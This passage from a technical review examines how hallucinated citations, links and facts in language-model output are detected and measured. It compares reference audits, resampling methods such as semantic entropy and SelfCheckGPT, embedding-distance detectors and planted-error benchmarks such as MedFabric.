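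They applied this test to about 23,000 addresses from ten models and research agents, most of which date from 2024 or 2025. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's links were dead, and between 3.0% and 13.3% were hallucinated. Five of the ten systems show the range:

| System | Links | Dead | Stale | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
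| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, hallucinate links more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). But they tested only two agents, and Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight models with ordinary search.

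Four OpenAI models produced roughly 110 dead links, none of which were stale, meaning links to real pages that have since disappeared. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models write addresses without retrieving the pages. This may be right, but a model working from memory would probably recall some stale links too.

Rao and colleagues also call their hallucination rates lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive is incomplete. Suppose 1,000 links include 30 hallucinated ones and 50 to real pages that have gone offline, and the archive has copies of only 40 of those pages. The method would count the other 10 as hallucinated and report 40 instead of 30. They acknowledge this error in a footnote but argue that other errors outweigh it, such as leaving out dead pages that return a 403 code.

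The way ambiguous responses are counted can change the results even more. In a second test with 168,021 links, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links were dead. But 18% of its links went to Reddit, which limits automated requests, and the researchers counted all of those as live after checking some by hand. Counting them as dead would have raised the rate to 26.7%.

Models can use the same check to correct themselves. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, though most pages of this kind turned out to be live or merely blocked. The tool also can't catch hijacked identifiers, because those links work.

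### Two audits with very different totals

Two audits published in 2026 looked for fabricated references in the scientific literature. One found 4,046 in just over three years of biomedical papers, and the other estimated 146,932 in 2025 alone.

Maxim Topaz and colleagues published the smaller figure in *The Lancet* in May. They checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The system looked up the identifier attached to each reference and compared the record with the details in the citing paper. It ran mismatches through a series of filters designed to remove false alarms. It searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference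 as fabricated if it was in none of them. It classed references to real works with the wrong identifier as reference errors.

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, searching by title only. The first search left 4.9% unmatched. Removing non-academic sources lowered this to 2.33%, and cleaning up badly extracted titles lowered it to 1.54%, or about 1.7 million references. A Google Scholar search matched some of these, but many of the rest were real works that databases don't list.

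Zhao and colleagues measure how far the rate of unmatched references has risen above its level before language models came into wide use, and treat the excess as hallucinated. They don't label individual references as fabricated. For August 2025, the excess was 3,353 references on arXiv, 478 on bioRxiv, 767 on SSRN and 8,140 in PubMed Central. Extending the trend to the end of the year gives an estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references.

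The choice of corpus explains little of the gap, because two audits of the same archive, PubMed Central, disagree. PubMed Central accounts for 64% of the August total, and the estimate for that month alone is twice what Topaz and colleagues found there in three years. Fields do differ a lot, with an excess of 1.91% of references on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, and 0.21% on bioRxiv. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found hallucinated references in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences.

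The disagreement is clearer in rates per reference. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). With about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27% for PubMed Central in August 2025, about 20 times as high.

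Both audits use nearly the same basic definition of a fabrication, a title that matches no existing work. They would therefore miss many references that mix real and false fields. In one of Ansari's examples, a citation of a real paper omits two authors, adds one, and gives the wrong conference and year. A title search would find the paper and count the reference as real.

The two totals count different things, however. Topaz and colleagues counted individual references that remained after every filter, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess. If databases are slow to add the newest papers, or if authors now cite more works that databases don't cover, the excess would grow without any fabrication. Zhao and colleagues report that their estimates held up in sensitivity tests, and the Google Scholar search should reduce this problem.

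The most important difference is probably which references each audit could check. Topaz and colleagues checked only the 97.1 million references, out of 125.6 million, that had a PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter this audit only if it carried another paper's identifier. A reader's comment on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that software at the publishers or at PubMed Central attached many of these identifiers by loose matching. If so, fabricated references that matched nothing would be among the 28.5 million excluded.

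The excluded references could account for the whole gap. At Zhao and colleagues' rate, 10,000 references from PubMed Central would include 27 fabricated ones. About 7,700 of the 10,000 would have an identifier, and Topaz and colleagues' rate implies one fabrication among them. If the other 26 were all among the 2,300 excluded references, just over 1% of those would be fabricated, which is plausible. The filters could also have removed some fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues estimated their system's precision at 91% but didn't estimate its recall, so their total is best read as close to a minimum for PubMed Central.

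Both methods will also work less well as fabrications spread, because once enough papers repeat an invented title, a lookup may wrongly confirm that the work exists. Zhao and colleagues accept a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, and they found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but appear in other papers' reference lists. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS fabrications to the first version of another preprint, whose authors later corrected it.

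### False alarms among 97 million references

A very low false positive rate still produces many false alarms when a detector checks millions of references. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. A detector that caught all 4,046 but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the correct references would raise about 97,000 false alarms, and its precision would be only 4%.

If its precision was 91%, the audit wrongly flagged only about 360 references, or one in 270,000. It needed its filters to keep false alarms this rare, but each filter may also have removed real fabrications, and the audit did not measure its recall. The precision figure is also uncertain. Retraction Watch quotes Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces medical reviews, who noted that the validation used 500 records and that the letter gives few details of the methods.

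If a journal checks new submissions with 39 references each and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine references, about one paper in 26 would have at least one false alarm. In early 2026, about one paper in 277 contained a reference that Topaz and colleagues counted as fabricated, so the journal would query about ten papers without a fabrication for each paper with one. This seems acceptable if authors only have to send a link to the source, but not if the journal automatically rejects flagged papers.

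Current safeguards catch few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. They also estimate that 78.8% get past moderation on arXiv, where moderators don't systematically check reference lists.

### Real sources that don't support the sentence

A model might write that Lovelace stopped publishing because Babbage resented her success, and cite a real biography that doesn't contain this claim. If every field of the reference is correct, both audits would count it as real, and the AtomGPT checker would verify it if Semantic Scholar listed the book. The hallucination is that the book supports the claim, so it is a semantic fabrication even though it involves a citation.

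Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of error more common than invented titles and much harder to detect. They don't measure how common it is, but a 2023 audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang, cited by Rao and colleagues, gives some idea. In the four AI search engines audited, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences. The rest were not all false, since a source can support part of a sentence and a true sentence can have the wrong source.

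To catch such an error, a detector has to open the source, find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the claim. Rao and colleagues report that one system that does this, SemanticCite, classifies support with 84% accuracy. However, in their own tests, websites blocked automated access to between 7% and 17% of the pages each model cited, and most of those sites belonged to academic publishers.

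## Free-form text: resampled answers and embedding distance

Most claims in a model's free prose can't be looked up in a database the way a citation can. A detector can instead query the model again with the same question and compare the answers. When the model works from a supplied document, the detector can also measure how far the answer is in meaning from the document. Both methods can score any sentence, including a semantic fabrication, but each can barely detect a certain kind of error.

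### Ten answers to one question

A model should state a fact it knows every time it is asked, but its answers should vary when it is guessing. Two papers from early 2023 used this idea to detect hallucinations. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) defined *semantic entropy* for short answers, and *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compared each sentence of a longer passage with newly sampled passages. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) then tested semantic entropy on more models and tasks.

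The comparison between sampled answers has to ignore differences in wording. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the two that mean the same thing gives 0.33, which better reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer.

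The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in group $k$, then

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

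This is the *discrete* version, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to them, and Farquhar and colleagues found the two perform similarly.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when Ada Lovelace died. Seven answers say 1852 in various wordings, two say 1854 and one says 1851. The entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

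If all ten answers agreed, it would be 0, and if all ten differed, it would be $\ln 10$, or 2.30.

This entropy describes the question as a whole, so it would still be 0.80 if seven answers had given 1854 and only two 1852. SelfCheckGPT instead scores each statement. In one version, a language model checks whether each new sample supports a sentence, and the score is the share of samples that don't support it. With the ten samples above, "she died in 1852" would score 0.3 and "she died in 1854" would score 0.8. The difference matters less in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, because they graded an answer generated with little randomness, which usually belongs to the largest group.

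They averaged results over 30 combinations of five question sets and six open-weight models from 2023. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.79. Entropy over exact wordings reached 0.69, as did a classifier trained on the model's hidden states, and asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.70. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, report lower averages for semantic entropy on five Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, between 0.63 and 0.78. The two studies' questions and grading differ somewhat, so this may not be a real decline. In the probe experiments described earlier, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.71 on entities in long answers from Llama-3.3-70B.

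Mistakes in grouping cause some of the false alarms. LLaMA 2 Chat was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", both of which are correct. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the answers landed in separate groups and a correct answer got a high score.

### When the model repeats a falsehood

If all ten answers are 1854, semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a true date given every time. SelfCheckGPT also gives the false date a score of 0. More samples don't help if they all agree. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aim to detect errors that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong.

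They call the arbitrary errors *confabulations*. Kim, Gal and colleagues use the same word for nearly the opposite, an error that persists under every rewording of the question. Whether a detector "catches confabulations" therefore depends on the definition used.

It is hard to say how many hallucinations resampling misses for this reason. Farquhar and colleagues argue that arbitrary errors are one of the main kinds, because semantic entropy outperformed the trained classifier, which could in principle learn to spot any kind of error. This is weak evidence, since the classifier was simple and had 400 training examples per question set. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on far more answers outperformed semantic entropy by a wide margin.

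The share of errors that persisted after rewording in the tests by Kim, Gal and colleagues doesn't measure how many errors semantic entropy misses either. A model that gave a different wrong year each time would count as persistently wrong in their tests, but semantic entropy would flag those answers.

### Splitting a long answer into claims

Resampled biographies of the same person can differ without disagreeing, because one may discuss the person's family and another their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into claims and, for each claim, had a language model write questions that the claim would answer. The original model then gave three new answers to each question, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the claim. They averaged the entropy over a claim's questions to get its score.

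They tested this on 150 hand-labelled claims from 21 biographies written by GPT-4, and it beat two methods that ask the model whether a claim is true. With four answers per question, the entropy can take only five values. The questions may also contain a false premise. "Why did Ada Lovelace stop publishing?" assumes that she stopped, and a model that accepts the assumption could give the same invented reason every time.

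SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence with 20 complete new passages, so it doesn't need to write questions. Manakul and colleagues tested it on 238 biographies by GPT-3, in which annotators labelled 1,908 sentences. This test set, usually called WikiBio GPT-3, has an unusually high base rate of errors. The annotators marked 40% of the sentences as entirely hallucinated and another 33% as partly false. On the 201 sentences with two annotators, kappa was 0.75 for whether a sentence contained an error, but 0.60 when they also had to judge how serious it was.

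### Subject, relation, object

A sentence can contain several facts, and a single score doesn't show which one is false. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) splits answers into *triples*, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The false claim from the Lovelace biography becomes (Ada Lovelace, tutored, Sophia De Morgan), and the true one is (Sophia De Morgan, tutored, Ada Lovelace). The two triples differ only in the order of the names, so a detector that scores triples at least scores the unit that contains the relational error.

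The simplest version of the method extracts a set of triples $G_s$ from each of the new samples $S$ and scores a triple $f$ by how many samples lack it:

$$\text{score}(f) = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}[f \in G_s]$$

A triple that appears in 4 of 20 samples scores 0.8. Exact matching fails if one sample uses "taught" and another "tutored", so the language model that extracts the triples uses a shared list of names and relations. Another version skips the extraction from samples and asks a language model whether each sample's text supports the triple.

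Sawczyn and colleagues tested both on WikiBio GPT-3 and on their own FavaMultiSamples, a set of 460 answers by ChatGPT and Llama 2 with 20 new samples for each answer. Llama-3.1-70B did the extraction and checking. The table gives AUPRC.

| Test | Chance level | SelfCheckGPT | FactSelfCheck, counting matches | FactSelfCheck, reading samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio GPT-3, sentences | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
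| WikiBio GPT-3, triples | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| FavaMultiSamples, sentences | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

On WikiBio, SelfCheckGPT does better than FactSelfCheck when the items are sentences but worse when they are triples. This is partly because SelfCheckGPT scores only sentences, so each triple was given the average score of the sentences that contain it. The much lower figures on FavaMultiSamples are mostly due to its lower base rate.

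The counts behind the second row look worse than its AUPRC of 0.93. The better version of FactSelfCheck flagged 3,530 of the 3,705 hallucinated triples (95% recall), but also 832 of the 1,783 correct ones (a 47% false positive rate). SelfCheckGPT had about the same recall and a false positive rate of 68%. FactSelfCheck's precision was 81% because two thirds of the triples were hallucinated. At HalluEntity's base rate of 15%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 26%.

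GPT-4o labelled the triples against each person's Wikipedia biography, so it probably counted true details missing from the biography as hallucinations, as in FActScore. Triples look well suited to catching false connections between real things, but the results don't separate these errors from wrong dates or names, so we can't tell how many the method catches. Causal claims may be harder to check than simple relations, because a claim like "she stopped publishing because Babbage resented her" links two events, and one triple may capture only part of it.

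Finer detection did help with correction. When Sawczyn and colleagues asked GPT-4o to correct the GPT-3 biographies from memory, Wikipedia supported 23% of the resulting sentences. This rose to 25% when GPT-4o received a list of flagged sentences and to 31% with a list of flagged triples. However, checking about 23 triples per biography against 20 samples takes about 470 model calls, compared with 160 for SelfCheckGPT.

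### Claims as points in a network

Zhao, Peng and colleagues use short claims instead of triples, and newer models. GPT-5-mini splits an answer into claims and decides which of ten new samples imply each one. Lines connecting each claim to the samples that imply it form a network. SelfCheckGPT would in effect count these lines, whereas their method, SeSE, uses the shape of the whole network. It scores each claim by how uncertain it is that a random walk along the lines reaches it. This is meant to give high scores to claims in sparsely connected regions.

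The test covered 7,407 claims about people and things with Wikipedia pages, drawn from two existing datasets. DeepSeek-V3.1 hallucinated 28% of its claims and Gemini 2.5 Flash 27%. The AUROCs were:

| Model and dataset | SelfCheckGPT | Discrete semantic entropy | SeSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, FActScore | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, PopQA | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FActScore | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
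| Gemini 2.5 Flash, PopQA | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

SeSE scores highest in every row, but it beats semantic entropy by only 0.02 or 0.03 in three of them. Each row covers claims about just 100 subjects, so the smaller gaps could be partly chance. The AUROC changes more between DeepSeek and Gemini than between semantic entropy and SeSE. A worse detector can therefore score higher than a better one if they are tested on different models' answers.

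### One false claim, four hallucination rates

The Lovelace biography had errors of several kinds, and its hallucination rate rose from 25% of names to 100% of passages. A paragraph whose only error is relational gives an even wider range:

> Lise Meitner was a physicist from Vienna, born in 1878. She worked with Otto Hahn in Berlin. She fled to Sweden in 1938 and won the 1944 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. She died in Cambridge in 1968.

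Everything here is true except that Meitner won the prize.

| Unit | Hallucinated | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Claim | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Sentence | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Passage | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The first row asks only whether each entity is real. HalluEntity's labelling rule would probably mark the prize as hallucinated and give 10%.

In WikiBio GPT-3, the rates are closer together because GPT-3 made so many errors. GPT-4o labelled 68% of the triples as hallucinated and people labelled 73% of the sentences. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) counts 92% of the passages as hallucinated. With about three triples per sentence, more than 95% of the sentences would contain a false triple if the false triples were spread at random. Either the errors cluster in certain sentences or GPT-4o and the human annotators applied different standards.

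False alarms are also more likely for larger units of text, because FactSelfCheck gives a sentence the score of its highest-scoring triple, much as the probes gave an entity the score of its highest-scoring token. If each correct triple has a 47% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a fully correct sentence with three triples has an 85% chance of at least one.

### Measuring the distance to a document

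Resampling needs several extra answers for every question. A cheaper approach uses *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts on similar subjects have embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how similar they are. If a model answers from a set of retrieved documents $D$, the distance of its answer $r$ from the closest document is

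$$\text{distance}(r) = 1 - \max_{d \in D} \cos\big(\phi(r), \phi(d)\big)$$

where $\phi$ turns a text into its embedding. The detector flags answers whose distance is above a threshold. This tests faithfulness, not factuality.

Sinha averaged this distance with two other scores, one for whether the documents imply the answer and one for how many of the answer's words resemble words in the documents. He picked the threshold with *conformal calibration*, which guarantees a chosen recall. This meant scoring a set of known hallucinations and setting the threshold so that only 5% of them fell below it.

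With 595 known hallucinations, the threshold is the 30th lowest score. Whatever the scores measure, a new hallucination of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the 596 positions among them. The chance that it falls below the threshold is 30 in 596, or about 5%, so the detector should catch about 95% of new hallucinations.

For the same reason, the guarantee does not limit the false positive rate. A score chosen at random for each answer would also meet the guarantee, with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 95%. The guarantee also does not extend to other kinds of hallucination, because they may score lower than the ones used for calibration.

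With a target recall of 95%, the results varied enormously between test sets:

| Test set | Source of the errors | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote false answers to order | 94.5% | 100% |
| WikiBio GPT-3 | GPT-3's own mistakes | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six models' own mistakes | 94.5% | 88% |

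On Natural Questions, a swapped answer is about a different subject, so its distance from the document is large. On HaluEval, the same method flagged every correct answer. Sinha also gave 200 HaluEval examples to GPT-4o-mini and asked whether each answer was faithful to its document. It caught 67% of the hallucinations and flagged 7% of the correct answers (95% confidence interval 3% to 14%).

To compare the detector fairly with the judge, which had 67% recall, Sinha estimated the detector's false positive rate at 67% recall as well as at 95%. At 67%, it was still about 78%. He concludes that reasoning can solve the task and that embeddings lack the necessary information.

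The judge's lead is convincing, but the claim about embeddings goes too far. At 67% recall, random flagging would give a false positive rate of 67%, so the detector did worse than guessing. At every threshold reported for HaluEval, it flagged a larger share of correct answers than of false ones. The score must depend on some difference between the two groups, perhaps in length or style, that makes correct answers look more like hallucinations.

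In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Marín (2026) got much better results from embeddings on HaluEval's questions. He divides the angle between the answer and the question by the angle between the answer and the document. An answer that draws on the document should be closer to it than to the question, which makes the ratio greater than 1. AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.82 across five embedding models.

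The method is still not ready for use at 95% recall. If the scores of correct and false answers follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.80 means that catching 95% of the hallucinations requires flagging about two thirds of the correct answers. Marín reports that at a false positive rate of 5%, the ratio caught between 33% and 41% of the hallucinations.

### Wrong details on the right topic

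Marín sorts hallucinations by how they should look to an embedding model:

- *Unfaithfulness*, where the answer ignores the supplied document and stays close to the question.
- *Confabulation*, where the answer invents entities, mechanisms or concepts. This is a third meaning of the word, different from both of those above.
- *Factual error*, where the answer is on the right topic but gets a detail wrong.

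The ratio of angles is his detector for unfaithfulness. For confabulation there is no document, so he looks at the direction one has to move in to get from the question's embedding to the answer's. He averages this direction over many correct answers and checks how well a new answer follows it:

$$\Gamma = \hat{\delta}(q, r) \cdot \hat{\mu}$$

Here $\hat{\delta}$ is the direction from question $q$ to answer $r$, $\hat{\mu}$ is the average direction, and both have length 1. A low value suggests a confabulation.

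The AUROC was 0.96 on 142 confabulations that Marín wrote to represent the type. It was between 0.58 and 0.70 on three sets of human-labelled model answers collected by other researchers. The lowest figure, for WikiBio GPT-3, was not distinguishable from chance. He attributes this to labels that mix inventions with wrong details. That may be part of the reason, but examples written to fit a definition are also likely to be easier to detect than real model answers.

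For factual errors, Marín used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with true answers and popular misconceptions. A classifier trained on the embeddings had an AUROC of 0.73, but he argues that it had learned a difference in style, because the true answers tend to be long and hedged and the false ones short and blunt. When he computed the average direction on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was 0.54, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.60.

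This type is understandably the hardest. "She died in 1852" and "she died in 1854" are about the same event and differ by one digit, so their embeddings are nearly the same. The false statement about Meitner's prize has the same problem because she, Hahn and the prize often appear together in text.

Still, Marín overstates the case when he calls such errors invisible "by construction". He defines a factual error as one that geometry can't distinguish from a correct answer, so part of his conclusion follows from the definition. The test that gave 0.54 uses a single direction and discards most of the embedding's information, so its low score doesn't prove that the classifier's 0.73 came entirely from style. Comparing true and false answers of equal length and tone would be a better test.

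HaluEval doesn't fit the scheme well either. According to *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT wrote two false answers in different ways and then picked the one that was more plausible and closer to the right answer. The example in its instructions replaces U.S. Highway 60 with U.S. Highway 70, a wrong detail on the right topic. Marín nevertheless treats the dataset as a test of unfaithfulness, and his ratio detects the errors fairly well. Either many of HaluEval's errors are less subtle than that example, or the ratio also responds to how ChatGPT writes when asked for a false answer.

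The broad pattern agrees with the results for the trained detector HAD, which classified invented facts correctly far more often than altered ones. An embedding method and a trained language model have little in common, yet both did worse when the error was a small change to something real. Resampling doesn't have this weakness, because a model that is uncertain about the year will give different years, however similar their embeddings are.

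### Do better models make less detectable errors?

Sinha also argues from the false positive rates of 50% on WikiBio GPT-3 and 100% on HaluEval that embedding-based detection will get worse as models improve. In his account, GPT-3 made crude errors, whereas ChatGPT's training on human feedback led it to write plausible ones. When he read 30 examples from each dataset, he found mostly invented facts in WikiBio GPT-3 and mostly subtle distortions in HaluEval.

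But the two datasets differ in much more than the model. GPT-3's errors occurred naturally in attempts at correct biographies, while ChatGPT was instructed to write false answers, and the most plausible ones went into the dataset. Sinha describes the ChatGPT answers as real hallucinations, in contrast to the swapped answers in Natural Questions, but people constructed both sets of errors on purpose. The WikiBio texts are also longer, at about eight sentences each, which leaves more room for the meaning to drift from the source.

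The 50% false positive rate is also imprecise because it comes only from the correct biographies. If 92% of the 238 biographies contain hallucinations, at most about 19 are correct, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 30% to 70%. Human feedback doesn't clearly distinguish the models either. Sinha says the GPT-3 model that wrote the biographies predates such training, but it was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained with human feedback.

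RAGTruth allows a better comparison, because several models did the same kinds of task and their errors occurred naturally. The false positive rate was 89% for OpenAI's models, 88% for Mistral and 86% for Llama 2. There is no clear difference between models, but the test included only 65 correct answers in total, too few to detect a moderate difference.

The prediction could still be right. Obeso and colleagues found that errors in larger models' answers were harder for their probes to detect, and the models made those errors naturally, not on request. But resampling reached AUROCs of up to 0.89 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more capable model than GPT-3. Testing the claim properly would require giving several generations of models the same documents and questions, having people label the mistakes that occur naturally, and comparing recall at the same false positive rate.

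## Planted errors: detection rates by type in medical answers, encyclopedia text and agents' reports

Labelling natural mistakes by hand is slow because most text is correct. In *HalluPeer* (2026), annotators went through 1,161 peer reviews from NeurIPS 2024 and found 20 hallucinations. At that rate, finding 200 examples would mean reading more than 11,000 reviews, and comparing types of error would take about 200 examples of each type.

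Many researchers plant errors by changing something in a correct text and recording the change, so they know the label, type and position of every error before they run a detector. They can also make as many errors of each type as they like. GPT-4o produced the HAD test set this way, and Obeso and colleagues used planted mistakes to audit Claude's labels.

Belikova and Rykov (2026) call such data *synthetic* in *Mycelium*, their survey of hallucination tests. They also describe an intermediate kind, in which a model makes its own mistakes but researchers provoke them, for instance by withholding the document needed to answer a question. They warn that a detector's results on synthetic errors may not hold for natural ones, because the way errors are planted determines which errors occur and may leave traces that a detector can pick up.

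### One changed word in a medical answer

Writing style is one such trace. In the medical dataset MedHallu, people wrote the true answers and a language model wrote the false ones. *MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed that a simple classifier could tell the two apart with 88% accuracy from word frequencies alone. It needed no medical knowledge because it could rely on differences between human and model writing.

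To remove this shortcut, they built a new test set, MedFabric, in three steps:

1. GPT-4o rewrote each true answer in its own style.
2. GPT-4o planted one factual error in the rewritten answer, such as a changed entity, number, negation or predicate.
3. Two filters discarded errors that changed too much of the text or were too easy to spot.

In one answer, the planted error turned higher mortality in patients "with" head injuries into higher mortality in patients "without" them.

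The overlap filter uses a measure called ROUGE-L recall. It takes the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both answers and divides its length by the length of the true answer:

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{length of longest shared word sequence}}{\text{length of true answer}}$$

Replacing one word in a 20-word answer gives a ROUGE-L of 19/20, or 0.95, which is also the median in MedFabric. The filter was supposed to discard pairs below 0.7, but only 85% of the released pairs score 0.7 or higher.

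In the difficulty filter, GPT-4o receives a true and a false answer and has to pick the correct one. An error stays in the dataset only if GPT-4o picks the false answer. After both filters, MedFabric has 646 pairs.

Classifiers that use only surface features scored between 31% and 56% on these pairs. The 31% is suspiciously far below chance. The test pooled all the answers before splitting them into training and test data, so a classifier could be trained on a true answer and then give the nearly identical false version the same label. This could also hide a small remaining difference in style.

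### With and without the right passage

The detectors had to label single answers as true or fabricated. Kwok and colleagues report *macro F1*, the average of two F1 scores, one for finding false answers and one for finding true ones. Half of the answers are false, so random guessing scores about 50, and giving every answer the same label scores 33.

| Detector | Correct passage | Passage found by search | No passage | Unrelated passage |
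|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 90 | 60 | 47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71 | 68 | 57 | 35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62 | | 52 | |
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | 40 | | 34 | |

No detector scored much above 60 without a passage. Kwok and colleagues conclude that detection depends on whether the evidence is correct, not on how subtle the error is. Their data support the claim about subtlety, at least if subtlety means the number of changed words. One detector caught 73% of one-word changes and 60% of changes longer than ten words.

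The choice of detector still matters a lot. With the correct passage, scores run from 40 to 91, and a model built to judge whether one text implies another got only 57. Three annotators with biomedical training saw a retrieved passage and both answers, and their majority vote scored only 53. Kwok and colleagues attribute this to the passages, which often lacked the fact needed to expose the error. That explanation is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's score of 90 on retrieved passages, unless the annotators saw shorter excerpts.

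The results for unrelated passages look worse than guessing, which Kwok and colleagues interpret as models trusting a wrong passage. Qwen3-4B may instead have labelled almost every answer "fabricated", since an unrelated passage supports neither the true answer nor the false one. Its score of 35 is very close to the 33 that a detector gets by giving every answer the same label. Its recall and false positive rate would then both be near 100%. This is a guess, because the paper gives no false positive rates.

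Kwok and colleagues suggest that a detector should decline to answer when the question and the passage have few words in common. They tested this on an equal mix of correct and unrelated passages. When the detector declined the less similar half, macro F1 on the remaining answers rose from 61 to 74. But the unrelated passages were easy to recognise, because their average similarity to the question was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the correct ones. In practice, a failed search might return a passage about the right drug that doesn't mention the dose, and this check would probably let it through.

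### Negations, numbers and names

Kwok and colleagues also give the share of planted errors of each type that a language model with access to evidence caught:

| Planted change | Share of errors | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Entity or term | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| Number or dose | 30.5% | 76.5% |
| Negation | 10.7% | 58.8% |
| Direction, such as "higher" to "lower" | 2.6% | 82.4% |
| Added unsupported clause | 2.0% | 66.7% |

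Number errors are detected more often than entity errors, probably because a passage either contains "60" or it doesn't. Negation errors have the lowest detection rate, which Kwok and colleagues explain by noting that a flipped negation leaves every content word in place. This explanation makes sense, but the low rate is uncertain. About 58 of the 545 errors analyzed would be negations, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 46% to 71%, which includes the rate for entities.

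In this report's working terms, changed entities and numbers are structured-entity errors. The other three rows are closer to semantic fabrication, even when only one word changes. The pooled detection rate is about 70% for structured-entity errors and 64% for the rest, but the second group has so few errors that the gap could easily be chance.

### How a difficulty filter lowers the rate

Suppose researchers plant 1,000 errors, 800 easy and 200 hard. A detector catches 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, so its recall is 84%. Now they add a filter that keeps only the errors that a judge misses, and the judge has the same detection rates as the detector. The judge misses 40 of the easy errors and 120 of the hard ones. If the detector's mistakes on each kind are independent of the judge's, it will catch 38 of the 40 and 48 of the 120, and its recall on the filtered set will be 54%.

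The detector and the method of planting errors haven't changed. If the judge and the detector were the same model and always made the same mistakes, recall would be zero.

MedFabric comes close to this situation because GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the detectors. GPT-4o's score of 60 without a passage is therefore weak evidence of how often it would miss ordinary one-word errors. Surprisingly, this was the best score of any detector without a passage, even though the errors were selected for fooling GPT-4o.

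The filter may have been noisy. In a later test, Kwok and colleagues had two Qwen models choose between the true and false answers, shown in both orders, and each model picked the same answer both times in only about half of the pairs. Another model picked whichever answer came first 97% of the time. If GPT-4o had a similar bias, some errors passed the filter only because the false answer was in the favoured position.

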